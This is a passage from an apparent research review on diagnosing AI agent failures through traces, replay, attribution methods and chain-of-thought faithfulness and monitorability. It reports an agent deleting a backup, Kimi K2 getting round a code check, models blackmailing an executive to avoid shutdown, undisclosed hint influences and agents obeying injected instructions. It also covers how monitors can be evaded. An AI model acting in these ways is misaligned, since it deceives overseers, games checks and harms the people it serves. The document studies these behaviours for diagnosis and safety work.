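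Anthropic used this kind of weighting to measure how often its models, in certain computer-use training tasks, excused risky or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. It graded a sample from each family of tasks and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. The estimated rate for Mythos 5 was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late.

### Insights Generator

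A scanner requires somebody to decide what to look for. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, present a system that also proposes the patterns. A user asks a broad question, such as why an agent fails, and a coordinating agent divides the work:

1. Agents called Scouts typically read or search 50 to 200 traces and suggest patterns, with quotations as evidence. They also look for steps that the agent should have taken but didn't.
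2. The coordinator chooses the most promising suggestions and gives each one to an agent called an Investigator.
3. The Investigator tests the suggestion on the whole collection or a large part of it. A smaller model can read each trace and record a feature, such as whether the agent checked its result. The Investigator then counts the feature and compares groups, such as successful and failed runs.
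4. It labels the suggestion confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. It also supplies at least eight to ten pieces of evidence, each with a trace's identifier, a quotation and an explanation.
5. The coordinator requests more work or writes a report from the confirmed findings.

Of 250 attempts at expert-level exam questions, 112 used Python and failed. In 94 of those (84%), the code ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model. Agents cross-checked their results in 19 attempts and caught the mistake in none of them. The 84% is less informative than it looks, because code that runs properly but leads to a wrong answer will often contain this kind of mistake. The cross-checking result is more useful, since it suggests that agents should question their approach as well as their arithmetic.

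Manglik and colleagues tested whether the reports help people and coding agents to improve a harness. The main rival was Claude Code with sub-agents, which had the same division into Scouts and Investigators but no shared database of traces. Each figure below is the share of test tasks that the agent completed:

| Who changed the harness, and the tasks | Unchanged harness | No report | Rival's report | Insights Generator's report |
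|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, spreadsheets | 27.0% | Not tested | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Engineers, long professional tasks | 19.4% | Not tested | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| Coding agent, spreadsheets | 41–44% | 78% | 79% | 84% |
| Coding agent, long professional tasks (best round) | 21% | 24% | 22% | 29% |

In the spreadsheet study, six engineers worked from each report without knowing which system had written it. The 14-point difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.016). But everyone in a group had the same report, so the study compares two particular reports and doesn't measure how much each system's reports vary.

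The paper emphasises the 30-point gain over the unchanged harness. Some of this gain probably came from the engineers' own work, but there was no comparison group without a report, so the amount is unknown. It may be large, because the coding agent raised the spreadsheet score from just over 40% to 78% without any report. Insights Generator's report added six more points.

The quotations are less reliable than the counts. All 951 traces cited in the spreadsheet and exam reports exist, and every figure that the researchers could recompute from recorded labels was correct. However, only 62.0% of the quotations in the spreadsheet reports and 41.2% in the exam reports matched the cited trace word for word. The rest may be paraphrases, but the check couldn't confirm this. It also couldn't confirm judgements, such as whether 94 attempts used the wrong mathematical model. Readers should therefore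 check some of the cited traces before acting on a finding.

The evaluation also provides little evidence about very large collections. The largest had 296 traces, so a Scout that read 200 would have seen most of it before an Investigator tested anything. An analysis of the spreadsheet or exam traces cost about $44 on average, or roughly 16 cents per trace. At that rate, a million traces would cost about $160,000, though some of the cost is fixed and cheaper models would reduce it. Small samples are also likely to miss rare events. The Scouts can search for text beyond their samples, but they must first decide what to search for.

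### Docent and the problem with summaries of summaries

Transluce's tool Docent combines database queries with reading by language models. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives a four-step example. A query selects 100 transcripts, and a model writes one or two sentences about any mistakes in each. Another query collects these summaries, and a second model sorts them into five to ten categories. Users can inspect the steps and upload human labels to measure how well the models judge transcripts.

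Docent can also produce a report that cites runs for its claims. Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that each step can cite only what it received directly. In the example, the second model receives summaries, so it can cite a summary but not the transcript line that the summary is based on. A reader who doubts a category has to trace it back through the earlier steps.

Transluce advises against asking a model to confirm a difference between two traces, because the model is likely to describe one even if none exists. It is safer to have the model measure each trace separately and then compare the measurements. For example, Transluce used Docent to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored worse than GPT-5 Codex on a set of command-line tasks. Transluce reports on *3b1b Talent*, a 3Blue1Brown partner page, that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older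 one. It concludes that these time-outs explain the lower score. Rerunning both models with a longer time limit would test this, since some of the runs that timed out might have failed anyway.

The four-step method could easily miss the deleted backup. The storage agent read a ticket, deleted an object tagged "temp" and reported a lower bill, and no tool returned an error. A model asked about mistakes might write "none". The second model's input would not contain the word "backup", so it would put the run in a category such as "routine clean-up, completed successfully", along with perhaps 3,000 others. That description would be accurate for nearly all of them.

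The company could reduce this risk by sorting runs by their possible consequences before anyone summarises them. If the traces include tool arguments and results, a query could rank runs by the largest object each one deleted, and engineers could read the top fifty traces in full. The orders backup was the largest object in storage, so the run that deleted it would probably be near the top. The list would still leave out the run that added the faulty tag.

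## Which earlier steps led to an action or a failure?

Once a search has found the run that deleted the orders backup, engineers need to know which step to fix. The candidates include the ticket, the listing with its faulty tag, the model call in which the agent chose the deletion, and the delete call. An engineer or a language model can read the trace and judge which step looks responsible, or engineers can use replay, which means changing a step, rerunning the agent and comparing the outcomes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks replay as the stronger evidence. Reading the trace takes fewer resources, and it is the only option when nobody can restore the conditions of the original run.

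### Locating errors by reading

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is an early benchmark for finding errors in agent traces. It contains 148 traces of agents answering research questions or fixing software bugs, in which annotators marked the span and type of 841 errors. A model reads each trace and lists the errors it finds. The strictest score counts an error as correct only if both the span and the type match. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces. The software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models tested couldn't process them.

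In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) got much better results by changing the procedure. Their system, from the evaluation company Deepchecks, uses GPT-5.4 to judge each span separately and adds some checks on the whole run.

| Method | Research: right span | Research: right span and type | Software: right span | Software: right span and type |
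|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82% | 62% | 86% | 64% |

Madvil and colleagues define these scores as the share of error reports that were correct, so missed errors don't lower them. A system that reported only the most obvious error in each trace could score 100%. About 29% of the spans in TRAIL contain a marked error, so random guesses would pick a span with an error about that often across the whole benchmark. GPT-5.4 did no better than this when it read whole research traces.

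The labels have faults too. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a tool with malformed arguments. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the next two, although the model made the same mistake each time. In the storage run, the equivalent choice would be whether to blame the `delete_object` span or the model call that requested it.

### Finding the first mistake

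A complete list of errors may not help much with repairs, since later errors often follow from earlier ones. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, therefore had annotators mark the first mistake in each run. They then asked six large models to find it:

| Type of run | Best model | Found the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% |
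| Computer use | GPT-5.5 | 32.3% |
| Science | GPT-5.5 | 63.2% |

The science runs averaged 10 steps, against roughly 30 for the others. The models' wrong answers were often close to the right step. When the researchers accepted any answer within three steps of it, GPT-5.5's score on software engineering rose from 21.9% to 48.7%.

Two other tests had similar results. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports average accuracies of 40% to 44% for seven models, counting guesses up to three steps early as correct. On its hardest set of software tasks, no model exceeded 26%. The system in *TrajAudit* (2026) located 54% to 57% of errors in the middle of a run but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. An error in an early plan may have no visible effect for many steps, and the system then tends to choose the step where the damage becomes obvious.

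Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on labelled runs, and it located the first mistake in a run more accurately than the much larger general models did.

But finding every mistake in a run wouldn't always reveal why it failed. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites in *When to Intervene?*, and found that the agents later corrected 725 of them without help. An early error may therefore have nothing to do with the failure. Rahman and colleagues also found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs.

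A run can also end badly without containing anything they would label an error. They count a step as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and they judge the agent's thoughts and actions but not the results its tools return. In the storage run, the "temp" tag came from a tool result and the ticket permitted the deletion, so their annotators might have found no error unless they thought the agent should have checked for another backup.

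### A rule that ignores the trace

A method can score well at identifying the step that caused a failure without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always picks the last step as the cause. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, the rule was right 67% to 96% of the time and beat a GPT-4o judge on all three.

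The rule worked because of how the researchers had labelled the runs. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while the task was still possible. No step had made success impossible, so by convention the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end of the run.

They also used replay to look for a decisive step in each failure, meaning the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) in their main set had one, and on failures with a confirmed decisive step the last-step rule did little better than chance. The share of failures with a decisive step depends heavily on the task, and in one set of telecom support runs it was 87.4%.

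Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the trace, such as always blaming the first step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a widely used test in which a model has to name the agent and step responsible for a failure. On one half of that test, always blaming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, while published methods range from 12.5% to 51.6%. The best methods evidently use information from the trace, but the weakest do worse than this simple rule.

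In the storage run, this kind of replay would identify the deletion as the decisive step, because nobody could restore the backup afterwards. The company would then know when the loss became irreversible, but it would still have to work out whether to fix the ticket, the tag or the agent.

### Rerunning from one step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a chain:

*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), (*a*₂, *o*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*

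Here *s*₀ is the starting state, each *a* is an action, each *o* is the result it returned, and *y* is the final outcome's score, between 0 and 1. The model samples each action based on everything it has received so far.

To test step *k*, an engineer restores the state just before it, which is possible only if the company stored everything the model received. The engineer then changes the step and lets the agent continue to the end, many times over. The result is a distribution of outcomes to compare with the original run. Shah's software offers five kinds of change:

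- draw the action again from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace a tool's result
- edit the earlier messages
- switch to another model from that step onward

Rerunning the agent from the same point is the basic test because only chance can change the action. If the agent deleted the backup in the original run but does so in only 40% of the reruns, it could easily have acted differently from that point.

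This test has a complication, which Shah calls a confound. When the agent continues from step *k*, it also makes all its later choices again. Suppose the storage agent's first two model calls, which open the ticket and list the storage, make no difference to the outcome. The third call chooses the deletion 40% of the time, and the fourth only writes the report. Case A in the table shows what reruns would find:

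| Rerun starts with | Case A: backup deleted | Case B: backup deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First call, opening the ticket | 40% | 40% |
| Second call, listing the storage | 40% | 40% |
| Third call, deleting or keeping the backup | 40% | 90% |
| Fourth call, writing the report | 100% | 100% |

Only the third call matters, although the first three appear equally important. Rerunning from the first or second call saves the backup only because the agent also redoes the third choice.

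Shah's remedy is to choose the last step at which resampling changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, meaning the last step whose confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. In case A, this is the third call, which is correct.

The remedy works less well in case B. During the second call, the agent happened to write a plan to delete everything tagged "temp", which raised the chance of deletion from 40% to 90%. Drawing the third call again saves the backup one time in ten. With enough reruns, Shah's rule therefore selects the third call, even though the second raised the chance of deletion by more. With only 20 reruns, the ten-point effect might not be distinguishable from zero, and the rule would select the second call instead, so the answer can depend on how many reruns the company pays for.

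Comparing neighbouring rows avoids this problem. In case B, fixing the second call's actual choice raises the deletion rate by 50 points, and then fixing the third call's raises it by another 10. In case A, the whole 60-point rise comes from fixing the third call's choice.

Shah tested the method on small artificial models with known causes. In a three-step model whose middle step determined the outcome, the method found the middle step, and redrawing the later step had no significant effect. In a demonstration, a support agent had read a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The method selected the step where the agent decided on the refund, not the later call that issued it. These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are simple and the tools are simulated, but not how often the method would find the right step in a long run with real tools.

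### Sharing credit between steps

Some failures depend on two things at once, as the deletion may have depended on both the ticket's wording and the faulty tag. Suppose engineers reword the ticket, remove the tag or do both, and rerun the agent many times in each condition:

| What the engineers repaired | Share of reruns in which the backup survives |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Ticket only | 0.9 |
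| Tag only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Testing each repair alone gives it a credit of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The two credits add up to 1.6, but making both repairs raises the survival rate by only 0.8.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids this double counting. It adds the repairs one after another in every possible order, and averages what each repair contributes:

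| Order of repairs | Gain from the ticket | Gain from the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket, then tag | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Tag, then ticket | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two values now add up to the real gain of 0.8, but they don't show whether the company has to fix one fault or both. In the original case, it can fix either one. If instead either fault alone were enough to cause the deletion, the company would have to fix both to raise the survival rate from 0.1 to 0.9. Testing one repair at a time would then miss both causes, while the Shapley values would again be 0.4 each. Engineers should therefore report the four survival rates along with the Shapley values.

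The number of combinations doubles with each additional step. A run with 30 steps has more than a billion, so Shah estimates the values from a random sample of orders. His version keeps some steps as they were and redraws the others instead of repairing them, but averages in the same way. He tested it on an artificial run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third. They added up to 0.909, and the true total was 0.91. Testing the steps one at a time again gave too large a total.

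### Searching for a successful replacement

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, ask whether some replacement for a step would have turned the failure into a success. For each step in a failed run, a language model writes three corrected versions with small edits. The system tries each version and works through the rest of the run again. The step's score is

CRS(*s*ᵢ) = 1 if at least one replacement leads to success, and 0 otherwise.

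CRS stands for Causal Responsibility Score. If several replacements work, the system keeps the one that changes the fewest words. Bonagiri and colleagues tried this on four sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Failed runs | Repaired | How the researchers checked success |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | A model predicted the outcome |
| Short Python programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | They ran the program's tests |
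| Difficult web questions | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | A model graded the outcome |
| Medical web questions | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | A model graded the outcome |
| All | 1,299 | 555 (42.7%) | |

The overall rate of 42.7% is uncertain. Only the Python results come from running the finished work, while a model graded the web repairs. When people checked samples of those repairs, they agreed with the model in 90.9% of the clear cases for the difficult questions and 86.2% for the medical ones. Adjusting for the disagreements would reduce the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%, respectively. The Python counts also contain an error, since 523 successes and 488 failures add up to 1,011 runs, not the stated 947.

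The model writing the repairs also received the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate of individual repairs fell by 21 percentage points on the difficult web questions and 6 on the medical ones. Removing the answer made little difference in mathematics, and the Python repairs did slightly better without it. An engineer investigating a new failure often won't have a correct answer to supply.

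A successful repair doesn't necessarily show which step caused the failure. On the Python tasks, another method that criticises and rewrites the whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures without identifying any step. CausalFlow's repairs were smaller, which makes them easier to interpret, but a small edit to one step can still fix a run that went wrong at another.

In the storage example, almost any step before the deletion could be replaced with one that makes the run succeed. Instead of making the first call, the agent could ask the engineer who wrote the ticket to confirm which objects were disposable. Instead of making the third, it could ask for approval before deleting anything. Both steps would therefore score 1. CausalFlow finds steps where a change could have made the run succeed, whereas Shah's redraws estimate how likely the agent was to succeed without help.

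Chance can also raise the score. If an agent succeeds in 10% of reruns even when the replacements have no effect, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 27% of the time. Rerunning the agent the same number of times with the original step unchanged would show how much of the apparent improvement was luck.

### Tracing an action to particular sentences

Investigators may also want to explain an action that wasn't a failure. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing any action to earlier events in a run, and then to sentences within those events.

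The method keeps the recorded action fixed and reveals the earlier run to the model one event at a time. After each event, it calculates the probability that the model would now produce exactly that action. An event's score is the resulting change in the logarithm of the probability:

*g*ᵢ = log *p*(action | events 1 to *i*) − log *p*(action | events 1 to *i* − 1)

The method then examines the sentences in the highest-scoring events. One measure is how much the action's probability falls when a sentence is removed. The other compares the action's probability given that sentence alone with its probability given the full text. Qian and colleagues add the two, and the full-text term cancels out:

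sentence score = log *p*(action | the sentence alone) − log *p*(action | everything else)

A sentence scores highly if it makes the action likely without help and the remaining text does not.

In one example, a delivery agent changed a parcel's destination from the front door to the garage, as its instructions required in bad weather. The method traced the change to the step where the agent updated its memory after a user reported a storm. The entries for heavy rain and high risk scored highest. In another example, an assistant sent private address data to an outsider, and the method traced the leak to an instruction hidden in an email.

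The storage example shows how such scores can mislead. Leaving out the agent's own messages, the probabilities might be:

| Text revealed so far | Probability of the exact delete call | Gain in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 0.000001 | |
| The request and the ticket | 0.000002 | 0.7 |
| The request, the ticket and the listing | 0.6 | 12.6 |

The listing appears far more important than the ticket, but it would get a high score even if the tag had no influence, because the model could hardly have written a call to delete `orders-backup` before reading that name. To test the tag's influence, an investigator would have to remove only the tag and calculate the probability again. Removing the backup's whole line from the listing would also remove its name and size.

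The agent's own messages cause a similar problem. If the agent wrote "I will now delete orders-backup" just before the call, that sentence would make the call very likely and could get most of the credit for it, but this wouldn't explain why the agent wrote the sentence.

The method takes less compute than replay because the agent doesn't have to finish the run again. But it needs a model that gives the probability of a chosen piece of text. Qian and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download, both to run the agents and to analyse them.

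The researchers validated the method on eight runs they had designed. Five people independently marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. The method's top sentence was one of these sentences 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the next-best methods. These percentages match 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases.

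This shows that the method usually picks the sentence that people judge important. People could share a mistaken idea of what influenced the model, and a method that matched their choices would still score well. A stronger test would be to remove the sentence the method ranks highest, rerun the agent many times, and compare the results with reruns where a different sentence of similar length was removed.

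### A decisive step can fit several aims

Suppose the reruns show that the third model call was decisive and that removing the tag usually saves the backup. The agent could still have been trying either to save money within the company's rules or to cut the bill by any means it could later justify. Removing the tag would stop it in both cases, because it would no longer have permission or an excuse. To tell the two aims apart, engineers would have to change the situation so that they lead to different actions, for example by letting the agent save a lot of money by clearly breaking a rule when nobody is likely to notice.

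## Does the agent's own stated reasoning explain its action?

An engineer can read the chain of thought the storage agent wrote before it requested the deletion, or ask the agent the next morning why it deleted the backup. The chain of thought may have helped cause the deletion, while the later answer can only describe it, rightly or wrongly. Researchers have tested both kinds of self-report, mostly on open models, whose full reasoning anyone can read.

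### What the chain of thought can reveal

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so to solve a problem that needs more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) gives this as a reason to expect a model to state its goals and conclusions when it reasons about a complex situation. The argument is weaker for simple decisions, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of the written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. An agent probably needs written reasoning to compare hundreds of stored objects by size, age and tags, but it may not need it to notice that the largest one has the tag "temp".

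Text planted in a model's reasoning can change what the model does. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a reason for leaving out an obvious choice, such as Einstein, into the model's reasoning. Some reasons were absurd (hatred of humans) and others were plausible (pseudoscientists have misused his name). Across 50 such questions, the share of answers that included the obvious choice fell from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the type of reason.

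Investigators also read the chain of thought for ideas about what caused an agent's behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes got around a check on its code instead of fixing the errors the check found. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". Few engineers would have thought of laziness as a possible cause. The remark doesn't prove that it was the cause, but investigators can test the idea.

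### Influences that go unmentioned

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that biases in prompts changed models' answers without appearing in the models' stated reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found the same year that models' answers sometimes did not depend on their stated reasoning.

Most later tests plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint when the hint changes its answer. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

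Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in a share of these cases that ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. These rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Comparing them with the 2025 figures is therefore unreliable unless both studies classify the reasoning the same way.

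The final answer reveals much less than the reasoning does. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that when the reasoning acknowledged a hint, the final answer failed to mention it 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an effect, neither text acknowledged it. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that nobody asked the model what had influenced it, and a short answer to an exam question wouldn't normally include that. Under either explanation, an engineer who reads only the agent's closing report will often miss the influence.

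Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar failures without them. They asked 15 models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. For the first question it compared hemispheres, and for the second it wrote that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but the second rejects the kind of comparison the first relies on.

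Across 4,834 pairs of questions, the share with a clear contradiction of this kind ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models are biased towards yes or no and then produce arguments to fit, though they acknowledge that reversing a question might instead lead a model to retrieve different facts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on this test and badly on the hint test. Both results can be true because the hint test counts only answers that a hint changed, while the reversed-question test counts every pair, including the great majority where nothing skewed the model's answers. An agent could therefore report its reasoning honestly in thousands of ordinary runs and still leave out the cause of its action in the run being investigated.

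### Thought Branches

A chain of thought can also state a reason that made no difference to what the agent did. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which an AI model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. Some models then threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning often includes sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Such sentences suggest that the model blackmailed the executive to save itself.

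One way to test this is to remove the sentence and let the model continue. But models often restate the idea a few lines later. If engineers removed "this is the biggest saving" from the storage agent's reasoning, the agent might soon write "deleting this would save the most". It would still delete the backup, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the saving had no influence.

Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling repeatedly:

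1. They keep the text before the sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. They check whether the idea comes back, either in the replacement sentence or later.
3. If it does, they intervene again, until the idea stays away. The number of interventions is the sentence's *resilience*.
4. They compare the outcomes of runs without the idea with the outcomes when the sentence was present.

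The comparison uses a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = *D*(outcomes without the idea ‖ outcomes with the sentence)

It is zero if removing the idea changes nothing. The outcomes fall into six categories, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown.

The experiment used four open models, with 20 chains of thought per model that ended in blackmail and 100 continuations for each sentence. Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a change of roughly two to four percentage points if a model blackmailed the executive half the time. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing him about the affair, were more important.

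The paper says this challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail, but its discussion is more cautious. That caution is justified, because the emails about the 5 pm shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout. A model could respond to that threat without writing about its survival, so although the experiment shows that the sentences about survival had little effect, it doesn't establish how much the threat mattered. The influence of the plans is also less informative than it looks, because a model that plans to blackmail someone has nearly decided to do it, and the plan's influence doesn't explain why the model made the plan.

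The study also casts doubt on experiments that insert text by hand. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern barely changed the rate of blackmail. When the researchers instead resampled until the model produced such a sentence itself, the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped. Handwritten sentences often didn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored them. This may be another reason Project Ariadne's planted premise about the climate had so little effect.

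Text from outside the model can be effective, since the sentences Hao and colleagues planted had very large effects. But those sentences were instructions to leave one name off a list, which is easy to do and conflicts with little else in the reasoning, whereas a sentence expressing doubt has to overturn a plan the model has already begun to form.

### How an unmentioned hint affects the reasoning

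A hint can influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint had pushed a small DeepSeek model towards a wrong answer. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with longer and longer openings. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the text, and the rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible.

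In "nudged reasoning", a hint affects many small choices, such as which fact the model recalls and whether it reconsiders. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of direction, appeared 30% less often when the model was given a hint.

The "temp" tag could therefore have shaped the storage agent's whole chain of thought without appearing in it. The agent might have written more about the backup's age and never asked whether another copy existed. Every sentence could still be true, so an investigator looking for a false statement might find none.

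### Predicting an action versus explaining it

Many safety teams use the chain of thought to catch bad behaviour, which doesn't require a complete account of what caused the behaviour. Guan and colleagues (2025) define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. A sentence such as "I'll delete orders-backup now" is highly monitorable, even though it gives no reason for the deletion.

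*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three types of test that Guan and colleagues developed:

| Test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the agent's input and see whether its behaviour changes | Reasoning that reflects the change |
| Process | Set a problem with a limited number of routes to a solution | The route the model took |
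| Outcome-property | Ask questions whose answers have a known property | Evidence that the model used that property |

The intervention test comes closest to causal faithfulness, because the researchers know that the change made a difference. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores such a test as follows:

score = min(share of affected outcomes that the monitor attributes to the change / smallest share that the change must have caused, 1)

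Suppose the storage agent deletes the backup in 80% of runs with the tag and 20% without it. The tag must account for at least (80 − 20) / 80 = 75% of the deletions in the tagged runs. If the monitor attributes 60% of those deletions to the tag, the score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. But a monitor that attributed every deletion to the tag would get a perfect score, so researchers should also report how often it attributes deletions to a tag that had no effect.

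Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. But length doesn't guarantee that a reader can predict the decision from the text. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), raters read a model's reasoning up to the point where it revealed whether it would recommend honesty or deception. They correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations and 53% of the deceptive ones. The raters did better than the paper suggests when it describes the second figure as no better than chance. The sample was half honest and half deceptive, so when they predicted deception they were right about 95% of the time. But they missed nearly half of the deceptive cases, in which the reasoning read like preparation for an honest answer.

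*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) similarly found that all the tested models except GPT-4o gave almost the same step-by-step reasoning when they reached opposite answers to the same question, changing only the final attribution.

Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease" for GPT-6 Astra. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its evidence that Astra-class models could evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed them to. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The decline is still a problem for investigators, who rely on the same text that monitors read to work out what happened after something goes wrong.

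Even a perfectly monitorable chain of thought would not be enough for investigators to explain an agent's action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a chain of thought from which a monitor could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about the agent, but an investigator would still have to think of the right question. Nobody would ask whether the agent had mistaken a backup for a test file unless something in the text suggested it.

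### Asking the agent afterwards

When an engineer asks the storage agent why it deleted the backup, the model rereads the conversation and writes an answer that fits it. It may produce a good explanation just from the ticket and the listing, as an outsider could. If the harness has removed the earlier reasoning or compacted the conversation, the model has even less information to use.

Hao and colleagues tested such answers by asking their models why they had left out the obvious choice. An answer counted as disclosure if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own:

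| Model | Disclosed an absurd reason | Disclosed a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually gave another reason, such as to cover a wider range of scientific fields. Qwen3-8B showed internal activity associated with sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, while writing these answers. This correlation doesn't establish that sycophancy produced the answers.

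DeepSeek-R1's figures may be too low because the researchers appear to have questioned it after every answer with a planted reason, including the 44% of plausible cases in which it had named the obvious choice anyway. If all its disclosures came from the other 56%, its disclosure rate in those cases would be about 63%. However, the figures in the plausible column could be too high, because a model might guess a plausible reason without remembering it. Asking the same question about lists that lacked the item for some other reason would show how often models guess.

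An agent's answers also depend on how someone asks. "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" implies that the model had a reason, which encourages the model to give one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that explanations can vary between runs even when the input is identical, and that sycophancy can produce coherent but misleading ones. An angry manager who asks the storage agent why it broke the rules may get a confession, as the founder of PocketOS did, while an engineer who asks whether the ticket was unclear may be told that it was. Researchers could measure this effect by adding the same question to many copies of one transcript and varying only the asker's stated identity and attitude.

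Investigators can use the same approach. They should word each question neutrally and put it to a fresh copy of the transcript, so that one answer doesn't shape the next. They should also ask questions that an experiment can check. "Would you have kept the backup if it had no tag?" is more useful than "Why did you delete it?", because engineers can remove the tag and see whether the agent keeps the backup.

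### Do explanations help people predict behaviour?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have more encouraging results. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts the decision for a patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

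gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models tested. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men, saying it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve.

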